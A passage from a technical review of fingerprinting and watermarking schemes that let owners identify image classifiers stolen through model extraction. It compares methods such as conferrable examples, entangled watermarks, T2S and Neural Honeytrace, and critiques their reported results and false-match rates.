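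Lukas and colleagues tested attackers of this sort who had true labels for 50% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 data. The fingerprint survived at 50%, and the match rate fell as the share rose. An attacker with this many labels would have little need for the source model, since half of CIFAR-10 is 25,000 labels and the extraction experiments described earlier reached 93% accuracy with 4,000.

A good test should also show this decline, because a network trained entirely on true labels is a reference model. But the paper's definition of a surrogate has no degrees. It includes any model distilled from the source model or from another of its surrogates, which covers a student of a student and apparently also a network that took only a fifth of its labels from the source. A low match rate on such a network may fairly reflect how little the thief took.

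I would still accept the main conclusion for classifiers. The assumption about labels explains why someone would steal a model, but the argument that a thief with the weights can extract the model does not depend on it.

### Mistakes that only copies share

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools another trained separately. Such an image is useless for proving ownership. Lukas and colleagues looked for images whose wrong label transfers from the source model to its surrogates but not to independently trained reference models, and called them conferrable. They expected these images to exist because reference models learn from the true labels, while surrogates learn from the source model's labels, including its mistakes.

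For a set of models M, a picture x and a label t, they define Transfer(M, x; t) as the share of the models that give x the label t. With S for the surrogates and R for the reference models, the conferrability score is

Confer(S, R, x; t) = Transfer(S, x; t) × (1 − Transfer(R, x; t))

The score is 1 if every surrogate and no reference model outputs t. It is 0 if all the models output t or if none do. If nine in ten surrogates and four in ten reference models output t, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54.

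An owner cannot compute this score over all possible models, so the owner trains a sample. For CIFAR-10, Lukas and colleagues trained 18 surrogates on the source model's labels and 18 reference models on the true labels, all with the same architecture as the source model. The share of models that give a label changes in jumps, which gives an optimiser nothing to follow, so they replaced it with a smooth version. They average the surrogates' outputs into Surr(x) and the reference models' outputs into Ref(x), randomly dropping 30% of the values, and combine them:

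M_E(x) = softmax(Surr(x) × (1 − Ref(x)))

The softmax function turns the results into positive numbers that sum to one, so M_E acts like a single network whose output for each label is a conferrability score.

The search then starts from an ordinary picture x₀ and looks for an altered version x′ that minimises

L = H(1, maxₜ M_E(x′)ₜ) − H(M(x₀), M(x′)) + H(M(x′), Surr(x′))

where M is the source model and H, the cross-entropy, grows as two sets of outputs disagree. Minimising the first term raises the best conferrability score. The second rewards a change in the source model's answer, and the last keeps the surrogates' answers close to the source model's. No pixel may change by more than a fixed amount ε, on a scale where 1 is the distance from black to white.

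The owner keeps only pictures that score at least 0.95 on the 36 local models. Verification compares match rates in the usual way, with a separate decision threshold for each ε (75% for ε = 0.025).

### Results on CIFAR-10

The source model's accuracy was 89.30%. An attack succeeded if the copy's accuracy was at least 85.55% and its match rate fell below the threshold.

| Attack | Accuracy of the copy | Outcome |
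|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, four varieties | 87.25% to 89.59% | Fingerprint survived |
| Pruning 70% or 80% of the weights | 88.00%, 86.97% | Fingerprint survived |
| Pruning 90% of the weights | 83.36% | Copy too inaccurate |
| Retraining, same architecture | 89.22% | Fingerprint survived |
| Retraining, three other architectures | 90.05% to 90.91% | Fingerprint survived |
| Retraining on pictures from CINIC, a related dataset | 87.06% | Fingerprint survived |
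| Extraction method of Jagielski and colleagues | 88.74% | Fingerprint survived |
| Extraction method of Papernot and colleagues | 87.34% | Fingerprint survived |
| Knockoff, an extraction method | 84.55% | Fingerprint survived, copy too inaccurate |
| Transfer learning with CINIC pictures | 88.15% | Fingerprint survived |
| Transfer learning with the owner's pictures | 89.59% | Fingerprint removed |
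| Adversarial training from scratch | 89.75% | Fingerprint removed |

The three published extraction methods differ in how they use queries. The Jagielski method trains the student on a rescaled version of the teacher's probabilities. Papernot's method trains in rounds and, after each one, adds altered pictures derived from the student. Knockoff queries the teacher with pictures from another domain. Its copies were below the accuracy limit, so the attack would have failed at any match rate. Only the other two attacks are therefore very informative about the fingerprint.

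On retrained copies, the fingerprint had a ROC AUC of 1.0, against 0.63 for IPGuard, but the test used only ten unseen surrogate and reference models. Even with no false matches among ten models that are not copies, the false-match rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The perfect score applies only to retraining, not to the two attacks at the bottom of the table.

For transfer learning, the attacker started from a network trained on ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with smaller pictures. The network exceeded 80% accuracy after a single pass through the CIFAR-10 pictures, and the fingerprint did not carry over. Lukas and colleagues suggest that the network had received too few updates. The fingerprint did survive when the attacker used CINIC pictures instead. Retraining showed the same pattern, since surrogates trained on CINIC had higher match rates than those trained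 on CIFAR-10, although they were less accurate. In these experiments, stolen models were easier to identify when the attacker's pictures differed from the owner's.

The fingerprint fails more seriously against adversarial training. The thief constructs adversarial examples throughout training and teaches the student not to be fooled by them, so the student does not pick up the teacher's mistakes. With ε = 0.025, these students matched on only 15% of the pictures, below both the 75% threshold and the reference models' average of more than 50%. Adversarial training takes extra computation, but these copies were slightly more accurate than the source model. Lukas and colleagues propose using adversarially trained models when generating the fingerprint, but did not test this.

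A thief could also try to recognise the owner's queries and refuse to answer them. A detector trained on ordinary adversarial examples separated the fingerprint images from normal ones with a ROC AUC of 0.67 when the perturbation size ε was 0.025 or less, so a thief who used it would turn away many real customers. Larger perturbations were easier to detect.

### How much to change each picture

The owner has to choose ε, and the choice affects both kinds of error. Lukas and colleagues measured average match rates on unseen models at several settings, of which these are the smallest and the largest:

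| | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | 85% | 98% |
| Reference models | 42% | 75% |
| Gap between them | 43 points | 23 points |
| Conferrability score | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| Threshold | 63% | 87% |

The scores follow from the match rates, since 0.85 × 0.58 is about 0.49 and 0.98 × 0.25 is about 0.24. A larger change makes every network more likely to predict the wrong label. The surrogates' match rate had little room to rise, so most of the effect was on the reference models. IPGuard's k involves the same trade-off.

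On 100 fingerprint pictures, an average reference model should match on 42 at ε = 0.01, with a standard deviation of about 5 if the pictures are independent. The threshold of 63 is more than four standard deviations above that. At ε = 0.15 it should match on 75, with a standard deviation of 4.3, so the threshold of 87 is fewer than three above. The real risk of a false accusation is higher in both cases, because models differ and some innocent ones will match well above the average. The wider margin at small ε, together with the fact that small changes are harder to detect, makes a strong case for keeping ε small.

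Even 42% is high for an innocent model, since random guessing would produce 10%. Lukas and colleagues found that the fingerprint often pairs similar classes, such as cat with dog or automobile with truck. A reference model that misclassifies an altered cat image will probably label it a dog, so the chance of a match is closer to one in two than one in ten. Reference models trained on the same images as the source model also tended to share its weaknesses.

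The abstract trigger images of Adi and colleagues do not raise the match rate in innocent models, but a student does not learn them during extraction. Any fingerprint that carries over to a student must be connected to the ordinary task, which other good models have also learned. Conferrable examples therefore match innocent models more often than the trigger images do, but they also match extracted copies at a high rate.

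The search also overfits. The chosen pictures had nearly perfect scores on the 36 models used to find them, but at best 0.49 on new ones. Lukas and colleagues conclude that a larger set of models might help. Better settings might also help. With ε = 0.025, reducing the weight of the last two terms of the loss from 1 to 0.1 raised the average score from 0.40 to 0.49.

They repeated the experiment on 100 classes of ImageNet32, with five architectures and ε = 0.15. Retrained surrogates matched the source model on 76% to 99% of the pictures, and reference models matched it on 34% to 61%. The lowest surrogate match rate was only 15 points above the highest reference rate. The source model was only 55.7% accurate, so the result is weak evidence about strong classifiers on larger images.

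### The cost of 36 models

Training 36 extra models is a minor expense for CIFAR-10, where each takes about an hour on a rented graphics processor. For ImageNet, 36 models would cost about 1,550 dollars at the 43 dollars per run measured in the 2021 comparison. For the Google model that cost 61,000 dollars per run, they would cost about 2.2 million. Lukas and colleagues call the training a one-time effort but acknowledge that it may be impractical where even a single model is prohibitively expensive to train. The owner would also need new surrogates after each major update of the source model, though the reference models might still be usable.

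The owner would do some of this work anyway. A developer who compares several designs will have spare models, and an owner who wants a reliable threshold needs reference models for any fingerprint. On ImageNet32, Lukas and colleagues used 29 models of varied design, partly to imitate a developer who had compared several designs.

Peng, Li and colleagues (*Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, 2022) object to the "huge overhead cost" of training up to 30 models. Like Lukas and colleagues, they treat extraction as the central threat, and they also consider thieves who modify the copy afterwards. Their fingerprint uses a universal perturbation, a single pattern of changes that fools a network on almost any picture. The owner sends the suspect model pictures with and without the source model's pattern, and an encoder network judges whether its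 answers change as the source model's do. They report detecting copies with more than 99.99% confidence from 20 fingerprints. Their method still has the overhead, because the encoder has to learn from a collection of extracted and reference models.

### Later fingerprints, with and without extraction

Designers of later classifier fingerprints disagreed about whether to include extraction among the attacks they considered. Yang, Wang and Wang, in *MetaFinger*, assume that the attacker has an illegal copy, and report testing only changes to the model or its input pictures. Their fingerprint consists of noisy pictures that only the source model and its modified copies should recognise. To produce example copies with little computation, they add random noise to the source model's weights and fine-tune the result. They create more reference models in the same way, and with only six of them reached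 a 93-point gap between the average match rates of copies and reference models. Across their attacks on CIFAR-10, copies matched on an average of 99.34% of the pictures, while unrelated networks matched on 4% to 12%.

These figures are much better than those for conferrable examples, but they come from an easier test. An attacker with an illegal copy can use it as a teacher, as the argument about information implies, and Zong and colleagues found that an attacker who used the weights to train a fresh model escaped MetaFinger. The missing test therefore mattered even under MetaFinger's own assumptions.

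*NaturalFinger* (Yang and Lai, 2023) includes extraction in its threat model. It uses a generative adversarial network, which produces realistic images, to find natural-looking images on which derived and unrelated models disagree. For example, one group labels an image of a green bird as a bird, while the other labels it as a frog. Such images should be harder for a thief to recognise as test queries than noisy ones, and adversarial training should affect them less.

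Their benchmark contains 154 models. Of the 63 that count as copies, 15 come from distillation and 15 from Knockoff, so nearly half are extracted. They measure performance with ARUC, which Cao and colleagues introduced with IPGuard. ARUC takes the smaller of the share of copies caught and the share of innocent models cleared at each threshold from 0 to 1, then averages over all thresholds. ROC AUC reaches 1.0 as soon as every copy ranks above every innocent model, even if the gap is narrow, while ARUC is also higher when the gap is wide.

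NaturalFinger's ARUC was 0.91 over the whole benchmark, and the next best method reached 0.78. For conferrable examples at ε = 0.025, the average surrogate and the average reference model differed by about 30 points, so the ARUC would be only about 0.3 if every model's matching rate equaled its group's average. But the NaturalFinger benchmark is easier, because Yang and Lai trained the source model's family on one half of the CIFAR-10 training images and the unrelated models on the other half, whereas Lukas and colleagues trained their reference models on the same images as the source model.

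### Distillation in two schemes from 2026

Two papers by the same four researchers (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) show how the definitions have blurred. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* presents a scheme called AnaFP, and *LiteGuard* presents one that also works for tasks other than classification. Both assume a thief who has obtained the model itself and wants to disguise it. Both include distillation among the disguises, which the AnaFP paper lists as a "model modification attack" and the LiteGuard paper as an "ownership obfuscation technique". The distilled copies in the experiments are newly trained networks, so this is effectively extraction.

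AnaFP replaces trial and error over the distance from the boundary with a calculation. It starts from a picture xₐ that the source model classifies confidently and finds the smallest change δ that alters the label. The fingerprint picture is xₐ + τδ, where the stretch factor τ determines how far past the boundary it lies. The calculation restricts τ to a range:

1 + 2ε_logit / (c‖δ‖) < τ < m / (2L‖δ‖)

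The lower limit provides robustness. If a derived model's raw score for each label is within ε_logit of the source model's, the new label's lead over the old one shrinks by at most 2ε_logit. Just past the boundary, the lead grows with distance at a rate c, so it is approximately (τ − 1)c‖δ‖, which must exceed 2ε_logit. The upper limit keeps independent models from being falsely identified as copies. If an independent model scores the original label at least m above any other at xₐ, and each score changes by at most L per unit of distance, the model keeps that label as long as 2Lτ‖δ‖ is less than m.

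Suppose, with invented numbers, that c‖δ‖ is 4 and the upper limit on τ is 2. If derived models' scores shift by at most 1, any τ between 1.5 and 2 works. If a distilled student's scores shift by 3, τ must exceed 2.5, so no value works. One picture can therefore be unable to satisfy both requirements once the owner counts very different models as derived.

In practice, the owner estimates these quantities from six derived and six independent models. Near-worst-case estimates for the independent models left no usable pictures on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues used medians instead, which left 56 pictures, but the proof no longer covers every independent model.

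LiteGuard needs much less training. It pairs each of 100 fingerprint inputs with a single-layer verifier that turns the suspect model's output into a score, then averages the scores. Instead of training many example models, it uses snapshots saved during the training of the source model and one independent model. The main experiments therefore use no distilled students before the test.

The table gives ROC AUC for both schemes, over all attacks and for two of them separately.

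| Scheme and task | All attacks | Fine-tuning | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnaFP, CIFAR-10 pictures | 0.957 | 0.979 | 0.756 |
| AnaFP, CIFAR-100 pictures | 0.893 | 0.954 | 0.596 |
| AnaFP, handwritten digits | 0.963 | 1.000 | 0.792 |
| LiteGuard, CIFAR-100 pictures | 0.936 | 0.996 | 0.786 |
| LiteGuard, protein properties | 0.902 | 1.000 | 0.534 |
| LiteGuard, molecular properties | 0.803 | 0.834 | 0.645 |
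| LiteGuard, generated tables | 0.977 | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| LiteGuard, generated weather series | 0.971 | 0.964 | 0.991 |

The overall scores look strong because distilled students are only about a sixth of the copies in each test. Yang and colleagues report that, under distillation on CIFAR-10, AnaFP caught 80% of the students but falsely matched 22% of the independent models, or about 26 of 120. These error rates are too high to support an accusation, although the test might help an owner decide which suspects to investigate further.

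LiteGuard's two generation tasks are an exception, with nearly perfect scores under distillation. Their models return a whole table row or a stretch of a time series, which may teach a student more of the teacher's quirks than a single label or number would. The molecular and protein results show that this advantage does not extend to every task outside image classification.

Comparisons between schemes are also shaky. On CIFAR-100 with distilled students, a rival fingerprint called ADV-TRA scored 0.561 in the AnaFP paper and 0.816 in the LiteGuard paper, where it beat LiteGuard, even though the same researchers ran both tests with the same source architecture. The universal perturbations of Peng and colleagues scored 0.598 and 0.703 in the same two papers, far below the near certainty reported in the original paper.

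Neither 2026 paper compares its method with conferrable examples, although both cite them. The ROC AUC of 1.0 from 2021 and AnaFP's 0.756 come from different tests. AnaFP had to separate stolen models from 120 independent models of ten architectures, which is much harder than separating them from at most ten models, as in the 2021 test. Until someone runs both schemes on the same student models and the same independent models, there is no good evidence that passive fingerprints for classifiers have become better at surviving extraction since Lukas and colleagues made it a requirement.

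## Watermarks designed to pass into extracted models

A passive fingerprint depends on mistakes that a student happens to inherit. An owner who can retrain the model can instead plant a signal that a student is likely to learn along with the task. Jia and colleagues proposed the entangled watermark for this purpose in 2020, and later designers have used it as the baseline to improve on.

### Entangled watermarks

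A conventional trigger watermark disappears during extraction because the network learns it separately from the task. Jia and colleagues showed this in a network with one hidden layer of 32 units, trained on handwritten digits and watermarked with a small white square as the trigger. Pictures with the square activated fewer units than ordinary digits did, and different ones.

They train the network to process triggers and ordinary pictures in nearly the same way. The owner takes pictures from one class, such as the digit 1, adds a small square and labels them as another class, such as 9. During training, an extra term in the loss makes the network's internal activity for these triggers more like its activity for real 9s. If the same units handle both, a student that learns to recognise 9s from the source model's answers should also learn to respond to the square.

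The extra term is the soft nearest neighbour loss. For one layer of the network, it is

SNNL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ Σ_{j≠i, yⱼ=yᵢ} exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) ]

Here xᵢ is the layer's activity for picture i, and yᵢ is the picture's group, either trigger or ordinary member of the target class. The temperature T controls how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance. The fraction is the share of a picture's neighbours, weighted by closeness, that belong to its own group. If the triggers and the real 9s form two separate clusters, the share is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. If two groups of equal size are thoroughly mixed, the share is about one half and the loss is about 0.69.

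The owner wants the groups to mix, so training subtracts this term from the ordinary classification loss:

L = L_CE − κ Σₗ SNNLₗ

The sum runs over the layers, and κ sets the weight of mixing relative to accuracy. Training alternates between ordinary batches, where κ is zero, and batches that combine triggers with pictures of the target class.

To test the scheme, Jia and colleagues gave the attacker the source model's architecture and the owner's training pictures without their labels. Across six experiments, the extracted copies matched on an average of 38.39% of the triggers, compared with 5.77% for a conventional watermark. Both figures exclude matches that an unmarked model would also produce. Accuracy was on average 0.81 percentage points lower than with the conventional watermark, and the largest loss was 3.3 points, for a deep network that classified pictures of clothing. Embedding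 the watermark also required training on 1.5 to 2 times as much data.

The results were weaker on harder tasks. Copies matched on 65.68% of triggers for handwritten digits but only 18.74% for CIFAR-10, with a spread of about 12 points between runs. Even the source model matched on only 25.74% of the CIFAR-10 triggers. Jia and colleagues calculated that just under 100 queries would still be enough to claim ownership of the CIFAR-10 copies with 95% confidence, though that is a low standard for an accusation.

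They also tested whether the mark would survive changes to the copy. Pruning reduced the match rate below 20% only when the copy lost more than 40 points of accuracy. Pruning followed by further training did less damage to the copy, but the match rate stayed around 20% even after the attacker removed half the units. In this test, the attacker did the further training with labels from the source model, which carry information about the mark. An attacker with some correct labels would not have this problem. The 2021 comparison had also found that attackers could avoid the mark by starting the student from a public network.

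*MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) makes each trigger by combining two ordinary pictures from the task, such as part of an airplane and part of a car, and gives it a third label, such as "bird". One part of the loss keeps the network's outputs for these triggers close to its outputs for airplanes and cars, while another teaches it to answer "bird". A third part teaches it to give an ordinary label to pictures combined in any other way, which makes the watermark harder to find. Because these goals conflict, an algorithm adjusts the weight of each part of the loss during training. Extracted copies matched on an average of 83.25% of triggers, against a decision threshold of 30%. The average was 64.04% when the copy's architecture differed from the source model's.

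### Removal after extraction

A thief who starts with only query access ends up with a copy they can modify like any other stolen model. Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Class-feature Watermark* that designers focused on making the watermark survive extraction and neglected later modification of the copy.

They first measure entanglement. For each layer, they average the network's activity separately over the triggers and over ordinary pictures, then compute the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The entanglement score is the lowest value across the layers. When it was below about 0.3, the match rate in extracted copies fell sharply.

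Xiao and colleagues also prove that, for a simple fully connected network, this score sets a lower limit on a quantity that earlier work linked to resistance against removal. Entanglement should therefore help watermarks survive removal as well as extraction, but tests with existing removal methods could make entangled watermarks look safer than they are.

Their own removal attack fine-tunes the model to disturb the decision boundary around ordinary pictures. Both entangled watermarks and MEA-Defender alter ordinary pictures and give them a new label, so a boundary must run between each picture and its altered version. The attacker needs correct labels for only 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data, or 2,500 pictures.

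On extracted CIFAR-10 copies, the attack cut the entangled watermark's match rate from 99.65% to 5.88% and MEA-Defender's from 99.20% to 4.76%, lowering accuracy by less than one point in each case. An unmarked model gave the entangled watermark's secret label for 17.53% of the triggers, more often than the cleaned copy did, so an owner would have no evidence against that copy. MEA-Defender's match rate stayed above the 0.96% of unmarked models but was far below its 30% threshold.

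Xiao and colleagues state that eight earlier removal methods fail against entangled watermarks, but their detailed results for extracted copies do not support this. Three of the eight reduced the entangled watermark to between 5% and 10%, and one of these also reduced MEA-Defender to 5.20%. The older methods lowered the copies' accuracy by up to about 2.4 points. The new attack reduces accuracy less and works on more kinds of watermark, but the older methods could already remove both of these.

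### A class of unrelated pictures

Xiao and colleagues propose a replacement that uses only unaltered pictures. For CIFAR-10, the owner takes 150 pictures from ten classes outside the task and trains the network to give them all the same label. The fingerprint is that the source model and its copies put these pictures in one class, while an unmarked network spreads them across several. No trigger is an altered version of a picture with a different label, so the boundary that the removal attack exploits does not exist.

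After the network has learned the mark, the owner fine-tunes it with two additional terms:

L = L_Cri − λ₁ L_RepS + λ₂ L_CD²

L_Cri preserves the model's ordinary answers and the watermark. L_RepS is the cosine similarity between the network's average activity on watermark images and on task images, summed over the later layers. Raising it helps the watermark pass into an extracted model. L_CD² measures how far apart the watermark images lie along the directions in which extraction is expected to distort the network. Lowering it keeps these images together in the extracted model.

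In an ablation on CIFAR-10, copies gave the secret label for 57.33% of the mark's pictures without either term, 92.00% with the similarity term alone, and 91.33% with both. Replacing the new terms with the soft nearest neighbour loss gave 73.33% and reduced the source model's accuracy by more than three points, whereas the new terms reduced it by less than half a point.

Keeping the pictures together matters during removal because, as the copy changes, many of them move to a second label as a group. Xiao and colleagues therefore use a two-label rate, the share of pictures given either the secret label or this second label. The table gives their results for three image tasks, a text task (DBPedia) and a speech task. The two-label figures cover two extraction methods.

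| Task | Source accuracy, unmarked and marked | Secret label, after extraction | Secret label, after extraction and removal | Two-label rate, after both | Two-label rate, unmarked model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.55%, 93.26% | 91.20% | 65.60% | 74.67% to 79.33% | 12.00% |
| CIFAR-20 | 81.61%, 81.26% | 82.67% | 56.00% | 64.67% to 70.67% | 6.67% |
| Imagenette | 88.12%, 85.42% | 82.67% | 61.33% | 73.33% to 76.67% | 11.35% |
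| DBPedia | 98.17%, 98.03% | 93.12% | 73.45% | 80.64% to 88.72% | 15.39% |
| Speech Commands | 97.36%, 97.02% | 92.35% | 70.12% | 79.35% to 82.12% | 8.66% |

According to the abstract, at least 70.15% of the mark survives both steps, but the lowest two-label rate is 64.67%. An owner who chose the second label after seeing a suspect model's answers would find more matches in innocent models too. Xiao and colleagues argue that the second label is predictable from the geometry of the source model, so an owner could write it down in advance. The owner may not need the second label, because the rates without it, 56% to 73%, are far above what unmarked models reach even with two labels.

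The mark also withstood the older removal methods, all of which left the two-label rate on CIFAR-10 copies at 72.67% or higher. But none of the attacks tested, including the new one, targets a mark of this design. The new attack exploits a weakness of the older schemes that the class-feature mark is built to avoid. The tests therefore give little evidence of whether the mark would survive a thief who knows how it works and adapts to it.

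### Rehearsing the theft

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *T2S*, make the owner practise extraction while embedding the mark. The owner begins with a source model that carries an ordinary trigger watermark and an unmarked model that plays the thief's student. Training then alternates between two steps. In the first, the student learns to reproduce the source model's outputs on a batch of ordinary pictures. In the second, the owner measures the student's error on the triggers and adjusts the source model to reduce it:

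θ_T ← θ_T − μ (∂L_WM/∂θ_T + α ∂L_Utility/∂θ_T)

Here θ_T is the source model's weights and μ is the step size. L_WM is the student's error on the triggers, and L_Utility is the source model's own error on the task. The student never sees a trigger, so the owner can lower L_WM only by changing what the student learns from the source model's answers to ordinary pictures. This requires calculating how a change to the source model would alter the student's next training step, which takes a lot of computation.

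For CIFAR-10, the triggers were 500 pictures of trucks with a pattern that the owner had optimised beforehand, all labelled "frog". Rehearsal raised the share of triggers that worked in an extracted copy from 3.73% to 99.87%. The source model's accuracy was 89.54%, compared with 90.05% for an unmarked model.

Mei and colleagues compared their scheme with entangled watermarks both when the interface returns all the probabilities and when it returns only the top label. The figures are match rates in copies made with 50,000 queries.

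| Dataset | Entangled, probabilities | T2S, probabilities | Entangled, label only | T2S, label only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15.00% | 99.87% | 0.60% | 97.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.76% | 95.42% | 3.62% | 68.68% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 43.76% | 93.93% | 10.37% | 90.40% |

SSW, an earlier rehearsal scheme, uses the simulated student to adjust the triggers rather than to adjust the source model. Its better version reached 89.60% and 72.40% on CIFAR-10, so rehearsal in general accounts for much of the gain over entangled watermarks. In a third setting, where the attacker had no real pictures and generated 20 million artificial ones, every scheme had match rates of at least 65%. But on CIFAR-100 the models extracted this way were about 30% accurate, compared with 70% for the source model, so few attackers would want them.

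The T2S mark also passed to a second copy that the attacker extracted from the first. On CIFAR-10, this second copy matched on 99.93% of the triggers. Storing the first copy's weights at 4-bit precision preserved more than 95% of the mark but sharply reduced accuracy.

Adding true labels weakened the watermark more. When a smaller student learned from both the source model's outputs and the true labels, it matched on 73.87% of triggers on CIFAR-10, with a spread of about 19 points between runs. Some of that drop may come from the student's different architecture, since two other small architectures matched on 80.53% and 85.20% without true labels.

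Mei and colleagues did not test fine-tuning attacks on the copy, such as the one by Xiao and colleagues. This is an important gap because that attack targets altered, relabelled pictures, like a picture of a truck with a pattern and the label "frog". The mark could pass to the copy almost perfectly during extraction and still be easy to remove.

The scheme needs more time and memory for larger models. On a single graphics processor, one pass through CIFAR-10 took 425 seconds and 4.9 gigabytes of memory, or 137 seconds and 17.6 gigabytes with larger batches, and the scheme needs only a few passes. Mei and colleagues recommend it for models of moderate size that run on small devices.

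### Changing the answers instead of the model

Like DAWN, *Neural Honeytrace* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the source model unchanged and puts the watermark into its answers. Xu, Fang and colleagues first ask how a student model can learn a watermark when the thief's queries contain no triggers. They found that a model with the MEA-Defender watermark gives ordinary images a slightly higher score for the secret label when they resemble a trigger. A student can learn this pattern from ordinary queries and extend it to the triggers themselves.

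Their scheme creates the slope directly. For every query, the service compares the model's internal features with those of a secret set of watermark pictures and computes a similarity s between 0 and 1. It then mixes the model's raw scores with typical scores for the secret class:

l_mix = (1 − s^α) l_ori + s^α l_ref

With α = 2, a picture with a similarity of 0.5 receives an answer that is one quarter secret class. The service also replaces the entire answer with probability s^β, which is one time in eight for this picture when β = 3. This second step lets the mark reach a thief who sees only labels. The slight tendency is invisible in a single label but appears in the proportion of changed labels over thousands of similar pictures.

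The owner can add, remove or replace the mark without retraining. But the mark protects only against extraction, because a thief who steals the weights gets an unmarked model.

Xu and colleagues judged each scheme by its worst result over ten attacks, some of which try to recover the original answers from altered ones. These are the lowest match rates in the copies:

| Dataset | Entangled watermark | MEA-Defender | Neural Honeytrace |
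|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.10% | 11.60% | 36.60% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.00% | 2.00% | 29.60% |
| Caltech-256 | 0.00% | 8.20% | 20.40% |
| CUB-200 (bird species) | 1.60% | 4.00% | 25.60% |

The match rate determines how many queries an owner needs for a reliable accusation. Xu and colleagues calculate the number as

N = 2(z_{α/2} + z_β)² / d²

where d is the match rate, and the two z values depend on the accepted rates of false matches and missed copies. (This α and β are unrelated to the exponents above.) For one false match in 10,000 and one missed copy in 100, the top of the fraction is about 77. A match rate of 25.6% then requires about 1,200 queries, and one of 4% about 48,000. The paper's summary table lists half these numbers. The formula also treats the match rate as a difference measured in standard deviations, which overstates the number of queries when unmarked models almost never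 match. The real advantage is therefore probably smaller than the fortyfold saving it implies.

Many of the copies in these tests were also inaccurate. Without special countermeasures, copies of the bird classifier reached 42.61% accuracy under Neural Honeytrace and 74.08% under MEA-Defender, while both protected models were above 80%. Making the copy worse helps the owner, but it also makes a surviving watermark less impressive. The scheme looked weaker when the attacker had better data. When the queries came from CIFAR-10 itself instead of Tiny ImageNet, the copy's accuracy rose from 83.23% to 89.37%, and its match rate fell from 65.00% to 29.20%.

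The strongest attacker in the study had examples of the model's answers both before and after the service changed them, and trained a small network to undo the changes. This reduced every scheme's match rate to between 4% and 12%. Removing Neural Honeytrace left the copied model with only 64.19% accuracy, compared with about 86% for the other schemes. An owner who suspected such an attack could also switch to a new watermark without any training.

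### What the owner gives up

An owner wants a watermark that passes into copies, survives the thief's modifications, and leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. Improving one of these usually worsens another. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, an unmarked CIFAR-10 model had 93.55% accuracy. A simple trigger, made by blending a fixed pattern into pictures, did not reduce accuracy, but only about 40% of it survived extraction. The entangled watermark and MEA-Defender both transferred almost completely, but lowered accuracy by 1.6 and 7.6 points, respectively. The settings κ in the entangled watermark and α in T2S control this trade-off between transfer and accuracy. Mei and colleagues found that a lower α strengthened the mark in copies but caused some loss of accuracy.

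Xu and colleagues explain the conflict theoretically. When a service returns only a label, a correct label leaves no room for information about a mark, so conveying the mark requires some incorrect answers. The T2S results suggest that the loss of accuracy can be small. On CIFAR-10, its mark transferred through labels alone with 97.56% success on triggers, while the source model lost about half a percentage point of accuracy.

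The size of these drawbacks is uncertain for any given scheme, because laboratories get very different results with the same scheme. The table compares results on CIFAR-10 for copies trained on the original model's full output probabilities, with no special countermeasures.

| Test by | Entangled: source accuracy | Entangled: match rate in copies | MEA-Defender: source accuracy | MEA-Defender: match rate in copies |
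|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 85.41% | 18.74% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Lv and colleagues | Not comparable | Not comparable | 81.82% | 84.40% to 97.93% |
| Xu and colleagues | 90.44% | 39.90% | 90.12% | 61.80% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 91.98% | 99.65% | 85.93% | 99.20% |
| Mei and colleagues | 89.15% | 15.00% | Omitted | Omitted |

Mei and colleagues omitted MEA-Defender because its released code gave them lower match rates than most of the published ones. Some of the variation comes from differences in architecture, query images and the number of triggers. Even so, results for one scheme on one dataset range from 15% to more than 99%, so designers can make a new scheme look much better or worse by how they set up the old one.

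Trigger marks can also make a model easier to fool, a risk that accuracy on ordinary pictures does not measure. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Model Watermarking*, argue that existing trigger marks resist removal mainly because embedding them distorts the decision boundary around the triggers. The distortion barely affects ordinary test pictures, but an attacker can exploit it to fool the protected model with small changes to its inputs. Keeping the trigger secret does not prevent this, because the attacker can search for a change that works without finding the exact trigger. The distortion therefore protects a mark from weak removal methods but puts honest customers at risk, and the attack by Xiao and colleagues shows that a stronger method can target the distortion directly.

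Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safe watermark cannot depend on wrong answers. They use an image generator to produce realistic pictures that ordinary models misclassify, and teach the source model to classify them correctly. They also make the source model easier to learn from, so that models extracted from it acquire the same ability from a limited set of queries. They report that the watermark resists removal better than earlier schemes and does not make the model easier to fool. But correct answers are weaker evidence of copying than unusual wrong answers, because a rival could also classify those pictures correctly by training a better model.

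## False matches with models that were not copied

Most of what a student model learns during extraction is correct. The CIFAR-10 source model that Jagielski and colleagues copied had an accuracy of 95.75%, so an attacker who collected its labels for 100 new pictures would get about 96 correct ones. A competitor who paid people to label the same pictures would end up with nearly the same training set. The two resulting models will agree on most pictures and share many mistakes. Their training differs only in the few labels that don't match and in any probabilities the service returns to the attacker.

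A fingerprint that survives extraction has to rely on the small difference between copies and models that were not copied, which is why conferrable examples also match reference models on 42% or more of the pictures. A watermark that the owner trains into the model, such as the class-feature watermark, can widen this difference, but it also has to stay close to the ordinary task to transfer to a copy.

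### Few surrogates among many suspects

Suppose an owner tests 1,000 suspect models, of which 10 are surrogates. The test flags 95% of the surrogates and 5% of the other models, the false-match rate that Lukas and colleagues allowed in their 2021 comparison. On average it flags 9.5 surrogates and 49.5 of the 990 other models, so an accusation based on a match alone would be wrong about five times in six.

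The same test would need a false-match rate of about 0.1% for nine in ten of its matches to be correct. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would require testing roughly 3,000 reference models without a false match.

The result depends heavily on how the owner chooses suspects. If account records had already narrowed the list to 20 models, half of them surrogates, the same test would flag an average of 9.5 surrogates and 0.5 innocent models.

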